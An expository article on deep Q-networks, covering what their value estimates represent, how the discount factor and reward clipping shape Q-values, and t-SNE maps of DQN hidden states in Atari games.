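# What value networks in deep Q-learning agents represent

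## Deep Q-networks, value estimates and three senses of "represent"

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes in screen images from a video game and estimates the reward that will follow each action the player could take. An agent using the network takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) at DeepMind trained the first DQNs on seven Atari 2600 games. The networks used the same design for every game and outscored earlier learning methods on six games and an expert human player on three.

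The researchers gave the network only pixels, changes in the score, a signal when a game ended and the set of possible actions. It had to learn everything else in training, so we can't tell from the design which parts of the screen an estimate depends on. In *Seaquest*, where a submarine shoots at enemies and picks up divers, a high estimate may come from an enemy in the path of a torpedo, from the score counter, or from scenery that happened to be on the screen when points were scored. Two networks that differ in this way can play equally well as long as the game looks the way it did in training. The difference matters once the game changes, which is why we ask what a value network (any network that predicts future reward) represents.

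### From rewards to Q-values

DQNs belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) defines the basic terms. At each step the agent observes a state, which includes everything about the situation that is relevant to what to do next, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, called the reward. In the Atari work, the reward is the change in the game's score. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to each state.

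The agent's task is to find a policy with a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Now let $Q^*(s,a)$ stand for the highest expected return that any policy can reach after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This quantity obeys the Bellman equation:

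$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$, averaged over the possible next states. If an action earns 1 point, the best next action is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the action is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 10 = 10.9$.

Q-learning turns the equation into a training rule. The algorithm starts with arbitrary estimates and repeatedly moves each one towards the right-hand side of the equation. A small game allows a table with one entry per state and action. Atari games have far too many screens for that, so a DQN replaces the table with a network. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, give the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, in its now usual form:

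$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the weights being trained, and $\theta^-$ denotes an older copy of them, the target network, which the algorithm refreshes only after a fixed number of updates. DeepMind added this copy in the DQN it published in *Nature* in 2015, and training became more stable. When the game ends at the next step, the target is the reward alone.

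The training target for each state combines the real reward from one step with the network's own estimate for the next state. The network is never given the true return, so an error in its estimate for one state can spread backwards to earlier states in a game, just as correct information does.

Experience replay and exploration determine what data the network learns from. The agent stores its experience in a replay memory, which held the most recent million frames in the 2013 work, and each update uses a random sample of 32 stored steps. Consecutive frames are very similar, so random sampling gives each update more varied data. Replay also lets the agent use a single experience in many updates. To explore, the agent follows an epsilon-greedy policy, taking a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise the greedy action, which has the highest Q-value. Mnih and colleagues lowered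 epsilon from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames. Q-learning is an off-policy method because it estimates the value of greedy play from data produced by different play, in this case partly random and partly by older versions of the network.

The replay memory holds only experience from the agent's own play. If two things always appear together in it, such as an enemy's destruction and a higher number in the score counter, the loss does not favor either one as the basis for the network's estimate.

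### The Atari network and a trace from *Seaquest*

A single frame does not show which way a ball or a torpedo is moving, so the network receives the last four frames together, each in greyscale at 84 by 84 pixels. The 2015 design, which most later studies use, starts with three convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image and records how strongly each one responds at each position. The layers have 32, 64 and 64 filters, and the last one outputs a 7 by 7 grid of positions. A layer of 512 hidden units combines the results from all positions, and a final layer has one output per action. Atari games have between 3 and 18 actions, and one pass through the network gives the Q-values of all of them. Studies of what a DQN represents often look at the 512 hidden units, because the outputs are computed entirely from them.

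The 2013 network was smaller, with two convolutional layers and 256 hidden units, and its input was cropped to roughly the playing area. The later version shrinks the whole screen, so the score display stays in the image, with nothing to mark its digits as different from the rest of the picture.

In an early look at what the estimates track, Mnih and colleagues plotted the predicted value over 30 frames of *Seaquest*. The value jumped when an enemy appeared at the left of the screen. The agent fired a torpedo, and the value peaked just before the hit. After the enemy disappeared, the value fell back to about where it started. An accurate estimate of return would follow the same pattern, because discounting gives nearer rewards more weight and return doesn't include rewards the agent has already collected.

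The curve is good evidence that the network had learned something about how such an encounter unfolds, but weaker evidence about which features of the screen it was responding to. The enemy's arrival, the torpedo's flight and the shrinking distance between them happen together, and the researchers did not vary one while holding the others fixed. A network that responded to any moving shape at the left edge, and then to any small streak heading towards it, could have produced the same curve.

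### State value and advantage

A Q-value combines how good the situation is with how much the choice of action matters in it. For an agent that acts greedily, the state value is the Q-value of the best action, $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. It is zero for the best action and negative for worse ones.

Only the advantages affect greedy choice. Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 5.0, 5.2 and 5.5. The table shows the effects of two cues, which are features of the screen that affect the output. One cue raises all three Q-values by 2, and the other raises only the Q-value of moving left, by 0.6.

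| | No cue | Cue adds 2 to every action | Cue adds 0.6 to "left" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Stay | 5.2 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| Fire | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| State value | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.6 |
| Greedy action | Fire | Fire | Left |

The larger cue distorts every estimate, but only the smaller one changes the agent's actions. A network can therefore be badly wrong about how much reward is coming and still choose well. Finding that an irrelevant object changes the Q-values is not enough to show that the object influences behaviour.

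Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the split into the network itself. After the usual convolutional layers, their dueling network divides into two streams, one for the state value and one for the advantages, and a last step adds them together. Plain addition would leave the split undefined, because adding 3 to the value stream and subtracting 3 from every advantage would not change any Q-value. The last step therefore also subtracts the average advantage. This shifts both parts by a constant but keeps the ranking of actions, so a trained agent needs only the advantage stream to act.

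In the same work, Wang and colleagues report how unequal the two parts can be. For a double DQN trained on *Seaquest*, the average state value was about 15, while the average gap between the best action and the runner-up was about 0.04, some 375 times smaller. (A double DQN reduces overestimates by choosing the next action with one copy of the weights and valuing it with another.) A researcher who looks for what changes a Q-value will probably find mostly things that change the state value. But a cue that affects two actions only slightly differently can reverse their order.

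The two parts can also depend on different areas of the screen. For the racing game *Enduro*, Wang and colleagues drew saliency maps of both streams, which show how strongly each pixel affects a stream's output. The value stream was sensitive to the road, the horizon where new cars appear, and the score. The advantage stream was sensitive to cars directly ahead. Even cues that take up little of the screen can matter for choosing an action. Zahavy and colleagues point to the few pixels that show whether the submarine in *Seaquest* has picked up a diver. Surfacing refills the air supply if a diver is aboard but otherwise loses a life, so those pixels can reverse the ranking of actions.

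A cue that adds the same amount to every Q-value on a screen favours no action there, but through the training target it gives an advantage to any action that leads to that screen. Suppose that moving left leads to a screen with the cue and staying put leads to one without it. Neither action earns an immediate reward, and the best Q-value on either screen would be 5 without the cue. The cue adds 2 to every Q-value on its screen. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the target for moving left is then 0.99 × 7, or 6.93, and the target for staying put is 0.99 × 5, or 4.95.

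If the cue did accompany higher returns in training, the resulting preference was correct there, so minimizing the loss would not have removed it. The preference can persist after the conditions that justified it have changed. But a trained DQN does not look ahead when it acts. It computes Q-values from the four most recent frames, so adding the cue only to the next screen will not draw the agent there. The preference can affect the agent's choice only if the current frames contain something that accompanied the cue during training.

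### Three senses of "represent"

To say that a DQN represents an enemy submarine can mean three things. It can mean that the submarine's position is decodable from the network's activations alone. It can mean that the network uses the position, so that changing its internal record of the position would change the Q-values. Or it can mean that the output keeps tracking the submarine even after the score, the background and whatever else used to accompany it have changed.

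An imaginary shooting game shows how the three senses of "represent" differ. The screen starts with twenty enemies, and each hit removes one and adds a point to the score counter. If a network's hidden units encode only the counter, the number of enemies can still be decoded from them, since it equals twenty minus the score. If the Q-values fall as the counter rises, the network also uses those activations. Now suppose an experimenter resets the counter to zero when ten enemies remain. The network predicts the reward that twenty enemies would bring, because its output tracked the counter rather than the enemies, although two reasonable tests, one for decodability and one for use, would have suggested that it tracked the enemies.

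*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists use the word "represent" and sorts the uses into three levels: a state that carries information about something, a state that carries useful information in a usable format, and a state that the system actually uses. Decodability belongs to the middle level when researchers test it in the usual way, with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the network's frozen activations. The decoder has to be simple because a state can contain information without having it in a usable format. Signals leaving the retina, for example, contain enough information to identify an object, but a simple decoder cannot extract it until the brain has processed them further. If any decoder were allowed, every network that preserved its input would count as representing everything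 on the screen.

A successful probe shows that the network could use a variable, but not whether it does. Baker and colleagues note that a state can hold relevant information in an easily readable form without affecting behaviour. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between the formation of a representation (the path from input to activations) and its use (the path from activations to output), and holds that probing alone cannot establish use.

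To test whether a network uses information, a researcher has to intervene, which means deliberately changing one element and observing the output. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, intervened on the activations of two networks that simulate the Atari games *Breakout* and *Pong*. Linear probes recovered object positions and scores, and more flexible probes did only marginally better. Zhang then shifted the hidden states along the directions the probes had found, and the networks' predictions changed in a correlated way. These networks predict how a game will unfold and are not DQNs, so the result is not direct evidence about Q-values, but combining probes with interventions would also work on a DQN.

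Researchers can also change the picture or the game instead of the network. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs that strike at cardboard cutouts with the general shape and movement of a worm. One can infer that the strike relies only on features the cutout and the worm share. They caution that this inference fails if the animal uses a different mechanism when the stimulus is unnatural, and the same caution applies to edited game screens. A saliency map provides weaker evidence because it measures how sensitive the output is to pixels without establishing which variable in the game those pixels stand for.

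Testing whether a value estimate tracks a variable requires changing the game so that the variable no longer occurs with the features that usually accompany it, then comparing the estimate with what happens. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a test on a dueling double DQN playing *Amidar*, a game in which the player earns points by walking along the line segments of a grid while five enemies patrol it. They rebuilt the game as a simulator that let them change one element at a time: remove enemies, move an enemy along its path, add a segment, fill in segments beforehand, or start the player somewhere else.

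In one case they filled in a single segment before the start. The change left the agent at least as close to finishing the level as before, and yet its total reward fell by a factor of about ten. With filled segments or a new starting position the agent often stood still until an enemy caught it. Could the altered games simply have been harder? Agents that trained on them from the beginning reached between 74 and 94 percent of the original agent's normal score in four of the five conditions, so for the most part they were not. (The exception was the removal of enemies, at 14 percent.)

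In the original game, the errors in the network's value estimates were small and fell evenly on either side of zero. In the altered games, the network always overestimated the return, with the largest overestimates where the agent did worst. Narrow experience was part of the cause, since an agent that began every training game with 50 random moves collected almost twice as much reward in all the altered conditions. Witty and colleagues concluded that their results cast doubt on how far DQNs learn general representations. They tested only one game, so the experiment is better evidence that tracking can fail than of how often it fails.

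Philosophers disagree about whether something must be capable of error to count as a representation. Harding proposed in 2023 that a network's activations represent a property only if they carry information about it, the system uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the last condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure. The dispute matters less for value networks, because a Q-value predicts a definite quantity, and one can check the prediction by letting the agent play on and measuring how much reward it gets.

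### Why findings about critics carry over only in part

Much of the evidence about what value networks represent comes from actor-critic agents rather than deep Q-networks. An actor-critic agent has one output that chooses actions, the actor, and another that predicts return, the critic. The two often share their lower layers. In PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm, the critic learns to match value targets computed from the agent's recent play. The actor learns to make an action more likely when it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely when it turned out worse.

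Researchers have studied such agents on Atari games and on Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games. The Atari benchmark usually has 57 games, all of them deterministic. Wang and colleagues observe that an agent that always starts from the same point in such a game could do well by memorizing a sequence of actions. Procgen addresses this by using a program to generate levels. An agent trains on a limited set of levels and then plays new ones, which makes it easier to see whether it has learned the game or the particular levels.

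A critic outputs a single number for each state, an estimate of the return under the agent's current policy, while a DQN estimates the return of greedy play separately for each action. After training, the critic could be deleted without changing how the actor plays. A DQN has no separate actor and uses its Q-values to choose actions, so it still needs them after training.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) uses an imaginary assembly line to show that choosing actions and predicting returns require different information. An agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. It earns reward for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The actor needs information only about whether the current part is defective. The critic, which predicts the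 return of a perfect inspector, needs the number of parts left. An actor with only the critic's information could do no better than reject every part. A DQN would need both kinds of information, because whether the part is defective determines which of its two outputs is higher, and the number of parts left determines how high they are.

Trained actor and critic networks specialize in a similar way. Garcin and colleagues compared PPO agents on Procgen whose actor and critic shared a representation to agents whose actor and critic had separate ones. When the representations were separate, the critic's activations held 35 percent more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20 percent less. Information about which action the agent had just taken rose by 23 percent in the actor and fell by 48 percent in the critic. It makes sense that the critic holds more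 information about the level, because future reward depends on everything ahead in the level, whereas the right move often depends only on what is nearby.

When the actor and critic share lower layers, their training objectives compete. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, warns that if the critic's loss dominates, the shared layers may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy. A cue found in these layers may therefore have been learned for either output.

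The state value is the part of a DQN that most resembles a critic. If a critic relies on a timer or a background, a DQN with the same training experience might well rely on it too when it estimates how good a situation is. Only a test on the Q-values can show whether the cue would also shift the advantages and so change the greedy action. Garcin and colleagues did not run such a test. They compared only on-policy algorithms, which learn about the policy that gathers the data, and left off-policy methods, which include Q-learning, to future work.

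## How the discount factor and reward clipping define a Q-value

A Q-value looks like a forecast of the points an agent will score, but in a standard DQN it is a forecast of something else. During training, the algorithm limits every reward to the range from -1 to 1, a step known as reward clipping, and then discounts it according to its delay. The network therefore learns to estimate

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\,\mathrm{clip}(r_{t+k}) \;\middle|\; s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

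where $\mathrm{clip}(r)$ turns any reward above 1 into 1 and any reward below -1 into -1. Researchers judge the agent by the plain sum of the rewards $r$, which is the score on the screen. Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards only in training and evaluated their agents on the unmodified games.

### The effective horizon

Most DQN agents for Atari have used a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every decision forever, its return is $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $\gamma$ is 0.99. This number is the effective horizon, a measure of how many decisions ahead the Q-values take into account. Because clipping limits each reward to at most 1, it is also the highest correct Q-value.

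Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and a standard agent repeats each action for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions a second. A horizon of 100 decisions is about 6.7 seconds of play. The table shows how quickly the weight of a reward falls with delay, and how much the third or fourth decimal place of $\gamma$ matters.

| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Weight after 300 decisions (20 seconds) | Weight after 900 decisions (1 minute) |
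|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 decisions, 6.7 seconds | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 decisions, 67 seconds | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 decisions, 11 minutes | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, but their weight shrinks gradually with distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 decisions away has 37 percent of the weight of an immediate reward, and one 12 seconds away has 16 percent. The horizon in seconds also depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that chose a new action on every frame would have a horizon of 1.7 seconds with the same $\gamma$.

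Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, explain that $\gamma$ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each decision. Suppose rewards keep their full value, but the game stops at random with probability $1-\gamma$ after every decision. The agent collects a reward $r$ that is $k$ decisions away only if the game continues $k$ times in a row, which has probability $\gamma^k$. The reward therefore contributes $\gamma^k r$ on average, the same as under discounting. This holds for every policy, state and action.

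On this reading, the effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions is how long the game would last on average. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the game would have a 14 percent chance of ending in any given second and about a 1 in 8,500 chance of lasting a minute. This imaginary risk is added to the real risk of losing, which the training target already covers by leaving out all later value when a game ends. The equivalence concerns the number that the network should output, which it can predict well without encoding anything about danger.

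### What clipping removes

Clipping lets agents use the same learning rate on games with very different scores. A point in *Pong* is worth 1 and a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger changes to the network's weights, so without clipping, no single learning rate suits both games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) reports the typical size of the gradient, the signal that drives each weight update, for double DQNs on 57 games. Without clipping, it varied between games by a factor of more than a million. Clipping reduced this factor to somewhat less than ten thousand.

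The drawback of clipping is that a Q-value then counts rewards instead of adding up points. *Jointly Pre-training with Supervised, Autoencoder, and Value Losses for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that in *Ms. Pac-Man* a dot is worth 10 points and a cherry 100. After clipping, both are worth 1. In *Bowling*, knocking down one pin earns the same clipped reward as knocking down all ten.

Van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with Pop-Art, a method that rescales the training targets to a similar range in every game and adjusts the last layer so that the network's predictions stay the same. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the clipped agent treated ghosts and pellets alike, while the Pop-Art agent hunted ghosts and scored more. In *Time Pilot*, the Pop-Art agent went straight for the mothership, which is worth many points, but the clipped agent scored more by shooting at anything that moved.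 Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attributed this to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both agents short-sighted. The Pop-Art agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference across all games was close to zero.

Later comparisons used actor-critic agents and slightly favoured clipping. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained a single IMPALA agent on all 57 games. With Pop-Art, its median score was 110 percent of the human level when rewards were clipped and 101 percent when they were not. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests that clipping works well because many Atari games are designed so that collecting many rewards of any size is a good way to play. An agent trained on clipped rewards has no way to detect when a game departs from this pattern.

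### Ten dots now or a bonus later

In an imaginary maze, both the discount factor and reward clipping can determine which route a greedy agent takes. If the agent goes left, it collects ten dots worth 10 points each, one per decision, starting immediately. If it goes right, it gets nothing for 300 decisions and then a bonus of 1,600 points. The routes are otherwise identical. The table gives the correct value of each route under four definitions of the return.

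| | Left: ten dots | Right: delayed bonus | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ = 0.99, clipped | 9.56 | 0.05 | Left |
| $\gamma$ = 0.99, unclipped | 95.6 | 78.5 | Left |
| $\gamma$ = 0.999, clipped | 9.96 | 0.74 | Left |
| $\gamma$ = 0.999, unclipped | 99.6 | 1,185 | Right |

A perfectly trained DQN with the standard settings goes left, and assigns that route a much higher Q-value, even though the right-hand route is worth 1,500 more points on the scoreboard. Raising $\gamma$ can't change this while the rewards are clipped, because the ten dots together count for up to 10 and the bonus counts for at most 1. Without clipping, the agent goes right once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.9907. If $\gamma$ stays at 0.99, removing the clipping changes the choice only if the bonus is above roughly 1,950 points.

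Raising the discount factor doesn't always favour the route with the larger delayed reward. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which one branch has rewards of 0, then 50, then -50. Its value is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$, which peaks at 12.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.5 and is zero when $\gamma$ is 0 or 1. A greedy agent takes this branch only at intermediate discount factors, because the gain adds little value at low ones and the loss almost cancels it at high ones.

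Delayed reward may partly explain why the values of a *Seaquest* agent, discussed in the next section, did not depend on divers. Discounting also makes predicted value depend on the length of a level in the Procgen game *Ninja*.

### Training with other discount factors

A discount factor of 0.9999 is less short-sighted than 0.99, but one reason not to use it everywhere is that learning can be slower. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains, a discount factor below 1 makes the Bellman update a contraction, so each full round of exact updates shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of $\gamma$. This guarantees that the error halves within 69 rounds at 0.99, but only within about 6,900 at 0.9999.

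That guarantee holds for exact updates to a table, but a neural network adds a problem. As Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018) point out in *Observe and Look Further*, successive states without rewards have almost the same value when $\gamma$ is close to 1. An update to one state's estimate then tends to change the next state's estimate too. Because the next state's estimate is part of the training target, errors can compound. Their DQN-style agent trained stably with a $\gamma$ of 0.999 using an added loss term that penalized changes to the next state's estimate.

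The same agent trained on unclipped rewards and compressed its Q-values with a function close to a square root, which turns 1,600 into about 55 and 10 into about 2.4. Large rewards stay larger than small ones, and Pohlen and colleagues proved that the compression doesn't change the best policy in games without randomness. The agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games, but it had also learned from recordings of an expert player, so this result can't be attributed to the longer horizon alone.

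In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) isolated the effect of the discount factor more cleanly, though in A2C, an actor-critic algorithm. They trained agents on 57 Atari games with a fixed discount, with no discount, or with one that the agent adjusted during training to improve its undiscounted return. The agents without a discount did very poorly overall, even though their training objective matched the evaluation. *Bowling* was an exception, where they outscored some of the best DQN variants of the time. The adjustable discount did slightly better than the fixed one. Its horizon varied widely between games, rising to around 1,000 decisions in *Robotank* and shrinking over training in *Double Dunk*.

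Agent57 (Badia, Piot et al., 2020), a descendant of DQN, also matches the horizon to the game. It learned to estimate Q-values for 32 combinations of a discount factor, between 0.99 and 0.9999, and an exploration bonus. At the start of each episode, a separate algorithm picked one combination, favouring those that had recently earned the highest undiscounted score. Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. The last game in which it did so was *Skiing*, after 78 billion frames. Missing a gate early in *Skiing* adds a time penalty that affects the reward only at the end.

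Badia and colleagues tested the effect of the discount factor separately from that of the exploration bonus by adding the choice of discount to R2D2, an earlier agent without the bonus. The number of games on which R2D2 beat the human benchmark rose from 52 to 54. A fixed $\gamma$ of 0.9999 was enough for R2D2 to beat the benchmark on *Skiing*, but made training unstable when they used it on every game.

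Fedus and colleagues asked whether an agent should use a single discount factor. People and animals tend to discount hyperbolically, giving a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$ for some constant $k$. Many people would take \$1 million today over \$1.1 million tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both dates were 365 days later. A fixed $\gamma$ can't produce this reversal, but the reversal makes sense for someone who doesn't know how risky the world is, because surviving for a long time is evidence that the risk is low.

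A hyperbolic weight is an average of ordinary ones:

$$\frac{1}{1+kt} = \int_0^1 \gamma^{kt}\, d\gamma$$

An agent can therefore learn Q-values for several discount factors in the usual way and combine them into an approximate hyperbolic Q-value. Fedus and colleagues first tested this in Pathworld, a small environment where longer paths have larger rewards and a hidden risk of dying varies between episodes. The combined estimate had a mean squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.57 for any single discount factor they tried. An agent with $\gamma = 0.975$ still chose the right path because its values, though inaccurate, ranked that path highest.

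"Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" tested Rainbow, a strong DQN variant, on Atari with ten outputs per action, each with a different discount factor and all computed from the same hidden layer. An agent that combined these values to approximate hyperbolic discounting beat the original Rainbow on 14 of 19 games. Another version learned all ten sets of values but acted on only one, and it did nearly as well. The benefit therefore came from learning over several horizons rather than from acting on hyperbolic values, probably because the extra learning improved the shared hidden layer. With the extra horizons, Rainbow's average score rose from about 11,800 to 65,000 on *Seaquest* but fell from about 21,600 to 900 on *Private Eye*. Each game had only three training runs.

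Two papers from 2026 add to this but don't settle which kind of discounting is best. Hyperbolic agents can abandon plans they have already begun if they measure delays afresh from each step. In *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), which addresses this flaw, an agent that discounted consistently over time beat an inconsistent one by 18 percent at the median over 50 Atari games. Both agents were hyperbolic, so the result doesn't show that either is better than ordinary discounting. *Q($\gamma_H$)* (2026) did not test Atari games, but mixed several discount factors whenever the agent chose an action in simpler control tasks. This helped most on *MountainCar* and *Acrobot*, which have delayed rewards, and did little for *CartPole*, where a single discount factor already worked well.

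### Does the discount factor belong to the task?

Textbooks usually include $\gamma$ in the definition of a task, along with the states and rewards. Discounting is sometimes part of the task, as when inflation makes money worth less next year regardless of who earns it. Atari games don't discount points, since a point in the last minute adds as much to the score as a point in the first. Hessel and colleagues therefore treat $\gamma$ as a setting that makes learning easier.

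Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed precisely how it does so. A regularizer is a penalty that discourages a model from fitting noise in its data. Suppose the task calls for a discount factor $\gamma_e$ and the algorithm uses a lower one, $\gamma$. Amit and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning, which updates each value towards the reward plus the next value, then makes exactly the same updates as an algorithm that keeps $\gamma_e$ and minimizes

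$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}\, r + \gamma_e V(s') - V(s)\right)^2 + \frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{2\gamma}\, V(s)^2$$

with $V(s')$ held fixed during each update and a suitably adjusted learning rate. The first term is the usual error with slightly enlarged rewards. The second penalizes large value estimates, and the penalty grows as $\gamma$ falls. Amit and colleagues state the result for learning the values of a given policy, but the same algebra works for the Q-learning target, because it only rearranges the update and leaves the next state's value as it is.

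Amit and colleagues measured how close value estimates on random four-by-four grids came to the true values at a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99. With little data, learning with a lower $\gamma$ gave more accurate estimates than learning with 0.99. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights helped about as much, as one would expect if discounting was working as a regularizer. They found a similar pattern for TD3, an actor-critic algorithm, on simulated robots. The best discount factor tended to be lower when there was less data, even though they scored the agents on undiscounted return.

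The penalty acts mostly on states the agent visits often, and in the grid experiments a lower $\gamma$ helped less when the data was unevenly spread. The data in a DQN's replay memory is very uneven because it comes from the agent's own play. Discounting may therefore restrain its estimates least for unusual screens, though Amit and colleagues didn't test this on Atari.

In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to treating $\gamma$ as a harmless setting. Their argument applies to continuing tasks, which never end, and agents that can't represent every policy. With a large enough table, some policy has the highest discounted value in every state, but a network of limited size may have to accept a lower value in some states to get a higher value in others. If policy A is worth 10 in one state and 2 in another, while policy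 B is worth 6 and 5, which is better depends on how much each state counts. The usual definition of an optimal policy doesn't specify this.

A policy's discounted value can be averaged over states, weighting each state by how much time the agent spends there under the policy. Naik and colleagues show that this average equals the policy's average reward per step divided by $1-\gamma$. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best, so one might as well maximize average reward directly. Q-learning instead acts greedily in each state, where $\gamma$ can change which action it chooses. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take equally long, the second has the higher average reward regardless of $\gamma$, but a greedy agent takes it only when $2\gamma^5$ is greater than 1, or $\gamma$ is above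 about 0.87.

For every finite task, there is a discount factor $\gamma$ above which the best discounted policy also has the best average reward. Nobody knows this threshold in advance, because it depends on how long actions take to have consequences. Learning also becomes less stable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Naik and colleagues accept that episodic tasks have a clear objective, the total reward in an episode, although they regard very long episodes as effectively continuing tasks. An Atari game ends and has a score, so the objection that there is nothing to optimize doesn't apply to it. Their narrower point, that changing $\gamma$ changes which greedy choices are correct, still applies. A researcher who wants a high score can therefore treat $\gamma$ as a tuning parameter, even though it is also part of the definition of the quantity the network predicts. A DQN trained with $\gamma = 0.999$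 estimates a different quantity from one trained with $\gamma = 0.99$.

### What "the agent maximizes reward" can mean

At its weakest, the statement means that the agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, which is true of any greedy DQN, however bad its estimates. A stronger meaning is that the agent's policy earns the highest possible discounted, clipped return. Training doesn't guarantee this, because the loss measures average prediction error over the replay memory, and a network can reduce that average while ranking actions wrongly in states the agent rarely visits. Most people take the statement to mean that the agent gets the highest score it can. That requires both accurate values and a game in which collecting nearby rewards of any size leads to a high score.

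Tests of what a value network represents should account for clipping and discounting. If an experimenter deletes the 1,600-point bonus from the maze, the correct state value for a standard DQN stays at 9.56, because the best action is still to go left. An unchanged estimate therefore doesn't show that the network failed to learn about the bonus. Comparing the estimate with the reward the agent goes on to collect is a fair test only if the experimenter clips and discounts that reward first.

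The Q-value for going right should fall by 0.05. This is small next to a state value of 9.56, but slightly more than the average gap of 0.04 that Wang and colleagues found between the two best actions in *Seaquest*. Even a bonus this distant could therefore decide between two nearly tied actions.

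## Breakout, Seaquest and Pac-Man: maps of a deep Q-network's hidden states

Researchers have mapped the activations of the 512 units in a DQN's last hidden layer to see what the units respond to. Each point on a map is one moment of play, and moments with similar activations lie close together. Zahavy and colleagues published such maps for *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Pac-Man* in 2016 and extended the work in 2017. They concluded that a DQN learns an internal model of its game without being trained to. The maps show much about how the agents played, but they are weaker evidence of what the networks recognize, because many features of a game change together during play.

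### How t-SNE draws a map

The maps come from t-SNE, a method that places points with hundreds of coordinates on a flat page while trying to keep neighbours together. In the notation of Bergam, Snoeck and Verma's *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025), it first converts distances between activations into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x_j-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\|x_k-x_i\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

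Here $x_i$ is the list of activations at moment $i$, and $p_{j|i}$ is close to zero unless $x_j$ is one of the points nearest to $x_i$. The algorithm sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. Researchers choose this number, called the perplexity.

The algorithm then places the points on the page, calculates probabilities $q_{ij}$ in a similar way from their distances there, and moves the points to minimize $\sum p_{ij}\log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, where $p_{ij}$ combines $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$. This sum grows quickly when neighbours end up far apart, but it is much less sensitive to the distance between groups that are not neighbours.

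In *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind had already used t-SNE to map a DQN's hidden states during two hours of *Space Invaders*. Screens that looked alike tended to land together, but so did some that looked different and had similar predicted values. For example, the orange bunkers that shelter the player made little difference to a screen's position near the end of a level. Mnih and colleagues saw this as consistent with a network that represents what matters for reward. But some agreement between position and value is automatic. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so screens with nearly identical activations must have nearly identical Q-values.

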